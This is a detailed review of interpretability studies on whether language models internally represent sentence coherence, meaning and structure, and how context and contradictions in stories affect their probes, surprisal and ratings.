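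The signal in the later layers is also hard to interpret. The sentences came from a fixed list that gave each profession a verb, expected objects and violating objects, such as "gravity", "moonlight" and "electricity". A probe with thousands of inputs could learn such a list. A classifier with one input can't memorise individual words, but it can still succeed if the violating words tend to shift the average for some other reason, perhaps because many are abstract or because they split into more tokens. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge that vocabulary may have leaked between the training and test sentences. They also point out that the violation was always the last word, which the network could exploit.

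A crossed design would make the words themselves useless as clues:

| | bread | ballads |
|---|---|---|
| The baker bakes … | coherent | anomalous |
| The singer sings … | anomalous | coherent |

Each verb and each object appears once in a sensible sentence and once in an anomalous one, so a classifier can succeed only by using the combination of verb and object.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also measured how many dimensions the hidden states spread across, separately for the sensible and the anomalous sentences. They used the participation ratio:

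$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i} \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and gives the variance of the hidden states along one of their main directions. If two directions each have a variance of 5, the ratio is 100 / 50 = 2, because the states vary equally along both. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100 / 82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

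In layers 1 to 6, the participation ratio was higher for the anomalous sentences, by up to 1.9 dimensions at layer 5. The two ratios met at layer 12, and after that the anomalous sentences had a slightly lower ratio. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the network first spreads its activity over more directions while it integrates conflicting cues, then settles on a stable interpretation.

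A simpler explanation is that the violating words were more varied than the expected ones. Early hidden states still depend heavily on individual words, so a more varied list would raise the participation ratio there whether or not the model represented the violation. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou report no significance test for the difference between the curves. The ratio also describes a whole set of sentences, so it can't show whether any one of them makes sense.

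### Averaging out the content or the structure

A hidden state at any layer could hold structure and meaning along different directions. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested this in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,100 short sentences covering 96 sequences of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, article, noun. Averaging the hidden states of many sentences with the same sequence should cancel out their different meanings and leave what the structure contributes.

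To get a vector for meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The translations share a meaning but differ in wording and often in word order. To remove structure or meaning from a sentence, they subtracted its projection along the corresponding average, as Li and Kim did with their grammar vectors.

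They measured what remained by comparing neighbours. Each original sentence had a partner with the same structure but an unrelated meaning. If sentence 80 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 12 among the originals, partner 80 should rank near the top of partner 12's neighbours. The similarity score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the ranks are random. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 100 gives a score of 0.9. To measure meaning, they used English paraphrases as the partners instead.

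When Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the hidden states of the last few tokens, the similarity between sentences with the same structure stayed above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases started low, peaked in the central layers and fell at the very end. In Gemma-3-12B, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped, so the depth at which meaning peaks varies between models.

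Subtracting the average representation of sentences with the same structure made those sentences much less similar to each other, and subtracting the average representation of paraphrases did the same for paraphrases. Subtracting the average of unrelated sentences generally had a smaller effect. Simple linear operations can therefore at least partly recover structure and meaning.

Removing meaning hardly changed structural similarity, but removing structure noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that two sentences still share a structure after their content is removed, whereas removing the structure may also remove information that contributes to meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. The structure average may also contain some meaning, because every sentence with the same part-of-speech sequence as "We must carefully observe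 the rules" has a pronoun, a modal verb such as "must" or "can", and a plural noun, which all contribute to what the sentence means.

A second pair of tests had different results. In one, a linear probe identified which of the 96 sequences a sentence had. In the other, Acevedo and colleagues checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three paraphrases closest to it. The table shows the best result at any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

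| Removed from the hidden state | Structure identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Structure average | 10% | 90% |

Here, removing structure makes the paraphrase slightly easier to find, raising the rate in Gemma-3-12B from 55% to 64%. This is plausible because the paraphrases were deliberately given a different structure from the original, so removing structure removes one difference between them. The choice of measure therefore affects whether meaning appears to depend on structure more than structure depends on meaning. Together, the two averages account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states in the central layers, so much remains unexplained.

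### Learning a separate subspace for each

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained a transformation to pull structure and meaning apart. They applied it to the average of the tokens' hidden states in Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The transformation is a matrix $Q$ that turns a hidden state $h$ into three blocks of numbers:

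$$Qh = (z_{\text{structure}},\; z_{\text{meaning}},\; z_{\text{rest}})$$

The study compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the entries of the hidden state, so it can separate structure from meaning only if they are already in different entries. An orthogonal matrix can rotate the space, and a general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew it. Suppose one entry holds $s + m$ and another holds $s - m$, where $s$ represents structure and $m$ represents meaning. Reordering the entries can't separate the two, but adding them gives $2s$ and subtracting the second from the first gives $2m$. Structure and meaning therefore have separate subspaces, even though each entry mixes them.

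For training, Saha and colleagues matched each of 3,900 sentences with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same structure but different content. They adjusted $Q$ to bring paraphrases together in the meaning block and sentences with the same structure together in the structure block, while pushing other sentences apart. They then tested $Q$ on 627 new sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 structural matches.

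In one test, they placed a single structural match among 70 paraphrases and looked for it among the sentence's nearest neighbours. A selective structure block should find it and a selective meaning block should miss it. The score $S_1$ compares their success rates:

$$S_1 = \frac{\text{structure block's rate} - \text{meaning block's rate}}{\text{structure block's rate}}$$

Rates of 80% and 5% would give a score of 0.94. $S_2$ reverses the roles, with one paraphrase among 70 structural matches. The table gives both scores when only the nearest neighbour counts.

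| Model | Score | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | $S_1$ (structure) | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | $S_2$ (meaning) | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | $S_1$ (structure) | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | $S_2$ (meaning) | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | $S_1$ (structure) | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | $S_2$ (meaning) | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Reordering the entries did little to separate form from meaning, while rotation and the more flexible maps separated them well. Scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size. With the invertible map, the smallest model had the highest scores, and the larger Pythia model did worse on meaning than the smaller one. In GPT-2 XL, the separation was about equally good at every layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models handle form in early layers and meaning in later ones.

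The scores don't show how often each block succeeds, because rates of 8% and 0.5% would also give 0.94. Shared words may raise the scores too, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often have many words in common. Their structural matches overlap much less, but "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Soldiers march through mud on their boots when retreating" still share "through", "on their" and "when". The structure block could be matching sentences by these small words instead of by their structure.

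A flexible enough map might also create a separation that the model doesn't have. Saha and colleagues checked this in an image model by training on random labels, and the separation vanished. They don't report the same check for the language models.

They also did not test whether the language models use the two subspaces. They did test this in small recurrent networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Removing either the motion or the colour subspace mainly harmed the corresponding task. A single direction in these networks predicted the strength of the motion signal well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Here too, a network hardly depended on a direction that was easy to decode.

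### What a sentence says and whether it makes sense

Structure and meaning, as these experiments define them, differ from fluency and coherence. A meaning vector records what a sentence says, whereas coherence is whether the things it says fit together. If "The baker bakes sunlight" were translated into six languages, the average of their vectors would capture the baker, the baking and the sunlight, but might not show that they don't belong together. A structure vector records which structure a sentence has, not how well it reads. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "The fatigued voyager ceased at a hostelry", but only the first is fluent.

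The two experiments could hardly have detected coherence or fluency, because their sentences varied little in either. Acevedo and colleagues asked language models to write meaningful sentences and dropped any structure that kept producing anomalous ones. Saha and colleagues also asked for meaningful sentences. A few odd ones remained, such as the one about soldiers marching through mud on their boots, but it counted the same in training as the one about whales, because both had the right structure.

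The crossed sentences about the baker and the singer show how a model could encode content perfectly and still have no readable signal for coherence. Let $v$ be +1 for baking and −1 for singing, and let $o$ be +1 for bread and −1 for ballads:

| Sentence | $v$ | $o$ | $v \times o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker bakes bread. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The singer sings ballads. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The baker bakes ballads. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
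| The singer sings bread. | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe can read both the verb and the object from $(v, o)$, but no linear probe on $v$ and $o$ can separate the two coherent sentences from the two anomalous ones. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the difference vector for coherence is zero. Coherence becomes linearly readable only if the model also computes whether the verb and object match, which here is the product $v \times o$. A subspace for meaning may or may not contain this product, and finding paraphrases doesn't show whether it does.

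Larger models do seem to compute something like semantic coherence. Lepori and colleagues' vectors distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". Because the two sentences contain the same words, this is better evidence about coherence than any result on paraphrases.

Saha and colleagues' training could be adapted to look for a coherence subspace by using different pairs. The four versions of the kettle sentence would be a start, because the fluent and clumsy versions of the sensible sentence share coherence, while the fluent sentences about the kettle and the staircase share fluency. But the two sensible versions also share their content, so training on them alone could produce another subspace for meaning. To prevent this, the training would have to match sentences on different topics, such as a clumsy but sensible sentence about a kettle and a fluent,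 sensible one about a dragon. If the resulting subspace still separated sense from nonsense on new topics, whatever the wording, it would represent coherence itself.

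## How context can rescue nonsense or hide it

Most experiments on sense and nonsense use isolated sentences, but whether a sentence makes sense often depends on what came before it. "The baker bakes sunlight" is semantically anomalous on its own but makes sense in a story where bakers make daylight. "The baker bakes bread" makes sense on its own, but not after a sentence saying that the baker makes only cakes. A coherence score for an isolated sentence can therefore be too low or too high for the same sentence in context.

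Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, measured how context affects people's ratings of how natural a sentence is. They machine-translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into four languages and back, which left many clumsy. One group rated the sentences alone, another after reading the three sentences that preceded the original, and another after reading three sentences from an unrelated article. Both kinds of context moved the ratings towards the middle of the four-point scale. The worst sentences gained 0.45 points on average and the best lost 0.08, probably because reading the extra text left people less attention for the sentence they were rating.

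Raters also scored both good and bad sentences higher in relevant context than in unrelated context. Since they were judging only naturalness, people's impression of fluency seems to depend partly on coherence. Language models' sentence scores generally matched the ratings better when the models also had the relevant context, and worse when they had an unrelated one.

### A thunderstorm that runs a portrait

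Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, used context to separate sentences that are merely odd from pure nonsense, which no context can help. They drew 40 sentences at random from each of five datasets of strange sentences:

| Dataset | What is wrong with its sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | An added adjective makes the event implausible | Dead ice is melted. |
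| BLiMP | A lifeless thing acts as if alive | Every pie knows Eva. |
| PAP | The subject, verb and object don't fit together | The moon revolves the album. |
| CConS | The sizes are wrong | A plane entered a car. |
| Cusp | Someone has scrambled a metaphor | The date was a bus. |

Wang and colleagues, and Li and Kim, tested their grammar probes on the BLiMP benchmark, but a few of its contrasts labeled grammatical are really about sense.

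For each sentence, two small chat models, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote a short context in which the sentence would make sense. Sixteen people rated the sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first alone and then with a context.

"The thunderstorm runs the portrait" got a 1 from both of its raters, but the rating rose to 6 with a context from either Phi or Llama. Phi's context changed what can happen in the world by describing a fantasy in which storms bring objects to life. Llama's context kept the ordinary world and made sense of "runs" by describing flashes of lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run.

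Across all the sentences, the average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.3 with Phi's contexts and 5.4 with Llama's. The pull towards the middle of the scale that Lau and colleagues found can't explain this rise, because 3.9 is already close to the middle. Some of the rise may come from the set-up, since raters who have just read a text written to justify a sentence may be inclined to score it higher. An unrelated context would have been a useful control.

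Much of the supposed nonsense made sense to raters even without context. Their ratings were spread almost evenly over the seven points. Both raters gave the top score to 36% of the ADEPT sentences, including "An entangled mammal plays". Olsen and Padó report that people marked 45.5% of the sentences as purely nonsensical without a context and 24.5% with one. These percentages must include sentences on which the raters disagreed. Each of the 200 sentences received four ratings with context, but only 56 of these 800 ratings were a 1, so at most 14 sentences (7%) can have received a 1 every time. Agreement between raters was generally low, with a rank correlation of 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

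Neither model could rescue some sentences, such as "The posterity conducts the origin". But a failed rescue doesn't prove that a sentence is nonsense, because each model often succeeded where the other had failed. A context can also rescue a sentence by simply inventing a meaning for it. One context explained "Small bush wins no more" as a saying among poker players, though Olsen and Padó found no trace of it online. If such inventions count, almost any sentence can be rescued. Most contexts did more than that, and the most common kind described a specific setting in which the words had a use.

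Without context, the models rated the sentences much lower than people did. Llama's most common score was 1 and Phi's was 2, near the bottom of the scale, even though the models could write contexts that made sense of many sentences they rated this low. People may have given higher ratings because they were seeing contexts throughout the task and had started to imagine their own. With a context, the models' ratings rose too. Llama's followed nearly the same trend as people's, while Phi gave the top score far more often. Olsen and Padó compare these trends rather than agreement on individual sentences, so it is unclear how well either model can identify sentences that no context would help.

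### An "again" with nothing behind it

Context can also make an incoherent text seem coherent. Words such as "again" and "too", which linguists call presupposition triggers, are useful for studying this because they take something for granted. For example, "Marta missed her train, too" presupposes that somebody else missed one.

Suppose a manager ate a pear, an assistant ate an apple, and later "the manager again ate an apple". The manager hadn't eaten an apple before, so "again" is unsupported. The assistant's apple is a distractor because it resembles what the reader is looking for but belongs to the wrong person. According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, readers search their memory with cues such as "eating" and "apple", and a partial match can mislead them.

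Kloostra, Nouwen and Dotlacil, in *Coherence illusions and failed binding in discourse processing*, tested short Dutch texts of this kind. People read incoherent texts more slowly than coherent ones and found them less acceptable. But a matching distractor made the incoherent texts more acceptable and tended to shorten their reading times, which is a partial coherence illusion.

A matching distractor also lengthened reading times in the incoherent texts when Kloostra and colleagues included the time readers spent looking back at earlier words. Readers looked back more when exactly one of the two earlier events matched, whether or not the text was coherent. Kloostra and colleagues think readers remembered the people and the events but failed to link them correctly. In *Memory retrieval in presupposition processing*, Schmitz (2024) reports similar interference from distractors in three eye-tracking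 experiments on presuppositions.

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave texts from these Dutch experiments to ten language models, six built for Dutch and four multilingual. They used two sets of texts with "again" and one with "too". In one of the "again" sets, a single person eats one fruit but not another. The table shows the average surprisal, in bits, of "an apple" in "Megan again ate an apple", and of the corresponding words in the other texts, for two of the Dutch models. Each extra bit halves the probability.

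| What Megan did before | Coherent? | GEITje (7 billion parameters) | GPT-Neo (125 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate a yellow apple, but not a green apple | yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Ate a yellow apple, but not a green pear | yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear, but not a green apple | no | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear, but not a green pear | no | 17.4 | 13.3 |

In the incoherent texts, mentioning an apple that Megan had not eaten cut GEITje's surprisal from 17.4 bits to 8.5, making the words more than 400 times as probable. All ten models ranked the four conditions in the same order.

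Surprisal also predicted how long people looked at the critical words. For GEITje, most of that relationship disappeared once the analysis included which of the earlier events matched. Surprisal therefore seems to predict reading times here mainly because the same matches and mismatches affect both.

### Coherence or repetition?

These results have a simpler explanation. Language models tend to favour any word that has already appeared in the prompt, which is called contextual entrainment. The text in which Megan eats one pear and not another is the only one that never mentions an apple, so its surprisal may be high only because "apple" is new.

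A fairer comparison uses the two texts that mention each fruit once. "Ate an apple but not a pear" supports "again ate an apple", and "ate a pear but not an apple" doesn't, although both contain the same words. Surprisal was higher for the incoherent text by 3.9 bits in GEITje and 0.9 bits in GPT-Neo. In the texts about a manager and an assistant, the difference was 3.6 bits for GEITje and only 0.1 for GPT-Neo. The predictions of GEITje, the larger model, evidently depend on who ate what, while GPT-Neo's depend mostly on whether an apple was mentioned. In the "too" texts, the Dutch models' surprisal was similar in the two corresponding conditions, so there is little sign that they tracked coherence there.

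Takmaz and colleagues also looked inside the models with a measure called attention entropy. Each attention head, one of many units in a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, divides its attention among those tokens. If $a_j$ is the share that goes to token $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

An attention head's entropy is 0 if it attends to a single word and 3 if it attends equally to eight words. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the heads whose entropy differed most between incoherent texts with and without a matching distractor were mostly in the second half of the layers. In EuroLLM, a multilingual model, the largest differences were in the middle layers.

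These differences probably don't have to do with coherence. Takmaz and colleagues measured the attention at "again", before "apple" appears. Both texts are still coherent at that point, because Megan did eat a pear and the next fruit could still be a pear. The texts differ only in whether they have named one kind of fruit or two.

Takmaz and colleagues then switched off the 25 heads with the largest differences by zeroing the information they pass on. The surprisal of "apple" stayed the same in the text that mentioned only pears and changed in the other three conditions. Switching off the same heads had much the same effect on the texts about the manager and the assistant, but in the "too" texts it affected all four conditions. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that the heads help encode both real and illusory coherence, possibly in a way that depends on the trigger word.

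Heads that made earlier words more likely to recur would produce the same pattern in the "again" texts. Switching them off would remove the advantage of "apple" in texts that had mentioned an apple and would change nothing in texts that had mentioned only pears. Takmaz and colleagues report no comparison with 25 randomly chosen heads. A more direct test would be to switch off the heads and measure whether the gap narrows between the two texts that contain the same words. If the probability of "apple" fell equally in both, the heads would be helping the model repeat words rather than track coherence.

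### Why low energy doesn't mean coherence

The other internal measure, energy, comes from research on artificial memories that retrieve a stored pattern from a partial cue. In a transformer, attention compares a query vector $\xi$ at the current token with key vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ at earlier tokens. The energy is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2} \lVert \xi \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\beta} \log N + \frac{1}{2} M^2$$

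where $\beta$ is a constant and $M$ is the length of the longest key. A query that closely matches an earlier key makes the sum larger and the energy lower. One would therefore expect low energy when the text contains the event that "again" needs.

The Dutch GPT-2 models showed nearly the reverse. At the word "apple", energy was generally highest in the coherent text with two earlier apples and lowest in the incoherent text with only pears. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the repeated word matched several keys and so raised the energy, but under the formula, extra matches lower it. With $\beta = 1$, if one key has a dot product of 4 with the query and another has 0, the logarithm of the sum is about 4.0. If both are 4, it is about 4.7, so the energy falls by 0.7. The higher energy must come from something else, perhaps the lengths of the vectors.

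Energy may still be a good measure of reading difficulty, which is separate from coherence. In *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026) found that a related measure improved predictions of reading times in three datasets, even after they accounted for surprisal and attention entropy.

Takmaz and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the final-layer hidden states of the medium GPT-2 to tell the four "again" conditions apart. It reached 71.88% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, but this overstates its accuracy because it was the best result on the test texts over 40 rounds of training. Most of its errors confused one of the two coherent conditions with the coherence illusion, so it was weakest at the distinction a coherence detector needs to make. Part of its success may come from recognising the texts in which the critical word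 was new.

### What isolated sentences teach a probe

A probe trained on isolated sentences to detect whether they make sense could succeed by learning which words rarely go together. It would then reject a sentence about bakers making daylight, but accept "the manager again ate an apple" even when the context mentions no earlier apple, because the sentence contains no odd combination of words. Testing the probe on whole families of sentences held out from training wouldn't expose the problem, since the same shortcut works on those families too.

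The same uncertainty applies to Lepori and colleagues' difference vectors, which they built and tested on isolated sentences. Nobody knows whether a preceding story about a kingdom where soup sets like concrete would move the soup bridge sentence towards the possible end of the scale. Olsen and Padó raise a related worry that models trained on labels given without context may be too strict with unusual but acceptable text.

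A better test would put the same sentences in contexts that reverse their labels:

| Context | The baker baked sunlight. | The baker baked bread. |
|---|---|---|
| The village bakery opened at six, as usual. | incoherent | coherent |
| The cloud kingdom had no flour, and its ovens could only turn mist into daylight. | coherent | incoherent |

A detector of odd word combinations would score the sentence about bread higher in both contexts, which is wrong in the cloud kingdom. The hidden state at the final full stop can reflect the context as well as the sentence, so a probe there could get both right. But it might do so only by detecting that daylight and sunlight share a topic. The test therefore also needs texts like those about the manager and the assistant, where swapping the two fruits changes the coherence without changing which words appear.

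Several people who have read the context should label each text. Olsen and Padó's raters often disagreed even when they had a context, so the share of people who find a text coherent would be a better target for the probe than a single yes-or-no label. The same precaution applies to longer texts, since an added explanation can make an incoherent story coherent.

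## Incoherence across a whole story

A story can contradict itself even if every sentence is fluent and follows naturally from the one before. Psychologists use such stories to study how people keep track of what they read. In a 1993 experiment, Albrecht and O'Brien had people read about Mary, who meets a friend at a restaurant. Some read early on that Mary loves junk food, and others that she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. The friends chat for half an hour and study the menu before Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. People who had read that she was a vegetarian took longer to read about the order, as Steiner (2011) recounts in *Individual differences in updating information during reading*.

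This design, the contradiction paradigm, suits language models well because the critical sentence is the same in both versions, so its grammar, length and word choice can't explain any difference in how a person or a model responds to it.

### What slow reading measures

In 1998, O'Brien and colleagues added a version in which Joan had told people as a joke that Mary was a strict vegetarian, so Mary's ordering a cheeseburger makes sense. People read about the order faster than after the real contradiction, but still more slowly than after the passage about junk food. Steiner attributes this to a passive memory process, in which the cheeseburger brings back whatever the text has said about Mary's eating, including information that no longer holds. When Guéraud and colleagues described a character's new trait in as many sentences as the old one, the slowdown disappeared. Reading time therefore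 responds to outdated information as well as to real contradictions.

A person may also fail to report a contradiction. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements without noticing the conflict. When later recalling the text, they often remembered only one of the statements, remembered neither, or explained the conflict away. A fair comparison between people and models needs both the response at the contradictory sentence and the judgment afterwards.

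### The trouble with shuffled sentences

For years, computational linguists relied on a simpler test of coherence. In the shuffle test, which Barzilay and Lapata introduced in 2008, a program has to tell a text from a copy with its sentences in random order. Both contain the same words, so word frequency can't distinguish them, but other surface cues can. Suppose a text reads "Marta bought a kettle. It was red. However, it leaked." If the last sentence moves to the front, the text opens with "However, it leaked". A program can reject that opening without any information about kettles, because "however" and "it" both depend on earlier text.

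Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained RoBERTa to tell original newspaper articles from shuffled ones, with 97.8% accuracy. They argued that the model had probably learned to recognise shuffling, which is only loosely related to coherence. They therefore also tested models without this training, by checking whether the models gave the original text a higher probability than the shuffled version.

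Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences. In a text of 20 sentences, shuffling single sentences can break all 19 links between neighbours, while shuffling blocks of five can break only three. As the blocks grew from one sentence to five, the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 fell from 95.3% to 85.3% on news articles and from 89.5% to 53.8% on Reddit posts. Human accuracy, measured only on news, fell from 97.5% to 94.0%. The model's success evidently depended a good deal on how many links were broken.

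Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, found a similar weakness using five-sentence stories. The smallest GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to the shuffled version of 86% of the stories. But when they shuffled only the first four sentences and measured the surprisal of the unchanged fifth, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. This failure is partly due to the test, since some shuffled openings still led naturally to the ending. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, but shuffling is a flawed test for stronger models too, because a high score may only reflect broken links between neighbouring sentences.

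### Twenty-five stories and six models

The contradiction paradigm leaves those links intact. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) applied it to six open models. They took 18 pairs of stories from a study of human reading, Rizzella and O'Brien's *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information* (2024), and wrote seven more with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. The two versions of a story share an introduction, critical sentence and ending, and differ only in the passage that sets up the conflict.

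They compared five ways of telling the coherent version from the incoherent one:

- The perplexity of the critical sentence, which is the exponential of its average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.
- A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the critical sentence.
- A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the story.
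- The model's own judgement of the story's coherence.
- The model's own rating of the story's quality.

For the ratings, they combined three wordings of the question with ten layouts, which gave 30 prompts per story. For the probes, they kept both versions of each story in the same set, either training or test. The table shows the accuracy of each measure. Guessing would give 0.50. The last two models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

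| Model | Perplexity | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Stated coherence | Stated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
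| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

In every model, the probe at the critical sentence was more accurate than the model's stated judgement, by 8 to 33 percentage points. The hidden states contain information that distinguishes the two versions at the moment of conflict, but much of it isn't reflected in the model's answer.

The ratings themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, are closer together than these accuracies might suggest:

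| Model | Coherence, coherent version | Coherence, incoherent version | Gap in coherence | Gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 0.31 |

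The gaps here are differences between the mean ratings. The paper reports slightly different gaps, such as 1.66 for Llama 3.1 70B, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. With either set, four of the six models lowered their coherence rating by less than a point when a story contradicted itself, and none lowered its quality rating by as much as half a point.

### Is the comparison fair?

The probe has an advantage over the rating because the experimenter trains it on labelled stories and chooses where to apply it. A model that rates a story has to detect the conflict without that help and then weigh how much it matters. One odd order at a restaurant leaves the rest of the story intact, so a score of 6 out of 7 may be defensible. De Langis and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so we don't know how much people would lower their scores for these stories.

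The prompts may also have shrunk the gap. One of the three wordings meant to measure coherence asks the model to "rate the quality of the story" and mentions coherence only when describing the ends of the scale. But a true-or-false question about whether the story seemed coherent did not improve the results, so neither the scale nor this wording can be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear how the paper turns judgements into accuracies. Qwen2.5 7B has an accuracy of 0.72 for stated coherence, although its mean ratings differ by only 0.02 points. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different questions or the differences in ratings were tiny but consistent.

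De Langis and colleagues conclude that written reasoning doesn't substantially improve the ratings. The Llama results support this, since the reasoning version had a gap of 0.20 and the ordinary 8B version 0.23. Qwen3 8B, however, had a gap of 1.17, far larger than that of Qwen2.5 7B. These two models differ in more than reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the improvement. The written reasoning also contained false alarms. For example, Qwen3 8B flagged a possible inconsistency in one story because a man called Bill exercised before and after his walks.

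### The explained cheeseburger

A probe that separates stories in which a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger from those in which a junk-food lover does could be detecting either contradiction or surprise. A coherent story can still be full of surprises. To distinguish contradiction from surprise, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of the stories, modelled on the one from 1998. In it, Joan overhears people discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes they mean Mary. The text still includes talk of health food and vegetarians before the order, so the cheeseburger remains unexpected, but it no longer contradicts anything.

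They trained new probes on each pair of versions and reported the accuracy at the best layer:

| Model | Incoherent or coherent | Incoherent or explained | Coherent or explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

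The middle column matters most because it shows whether the probes can separate incoherent stories from explained ones, as they should if they detect coherence. Their accuracy was only 0.41 to 0.64. If the test used both versions of all 25 stories, guessing would score between 0.36 and 0.64 about 95% of the time. Even the best score is therefore weak evidence of a signal, especially since it comes from the most favourable layer. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust representation of narrative coherence, and that the successful probes may partly reflect how unexpected the event was.

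Surprise alone doesn't explain the last column, though. The cheeseburger is expected in the coherent story and unexpected in the explained one, so a probe that detected surprise should have separated these two easily, but the probe did no better than guessing. The explained stories may lie between the other two kinds, as they do in human reading times, or the explanation may work in some stories and fail in others. There may also be too few stories to train a probe on a subtle difference.

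One further test would be to run the original probe, without retraining, on the explained stories. If it scored them the same as the contradictory stories, that would be good evidence that it detects surprise. A second test would use a neutral version that Albrecht and O'Brien wrote in 1993, in which Mary likes the restaurant for its quiet atmosphere and cute tables. These details give no reason to expect or rule out her ordering a cheeseburger. A probe that scored the neutral and contradictory versions the same would be detecting a lack of support from the earlier text, which is much weaker than a contradiction.

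An incoherent text can also have hidden states that resemble those of a coherent one. In the Dutch GPT-2 that Takmaz and colleagues studied, the hidden state for a coherence illusion was closer to that of a truly coherent text than to that of an incoherent one.

### Where the signal goes

The probes' accuracy dropped by 12 to 25 percentage points between the critical sentence and the end of the story. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the signal may fade as the model processes more text, or that it may stay at the critical sentence, where later tokens can still attend to it.

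Later text can't change earlier hidden states in these models, so the signal at "cheeseburger" remains, and "fading" can only mean that the hidden states of later tokens don't carry it. There is no obvious reason for the story's last token to carry it, because the question about coherence comes afterwards. The token just before the answer is a more relevant place to look, and it is where Lee put the probe for contradictions and paradoxes.

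An experimenter could test whether the answer draws directly on the critical sentence by blocking attention to it from the question and answer tokens. As a control, they would block another sentence of the same length. If the gap between the ratings of the coherent and incoherent versions disappeared only when the critical sentence was blocked, the answer would depend directly on that sentence. If the gap remained, other tokens would already carry the information.

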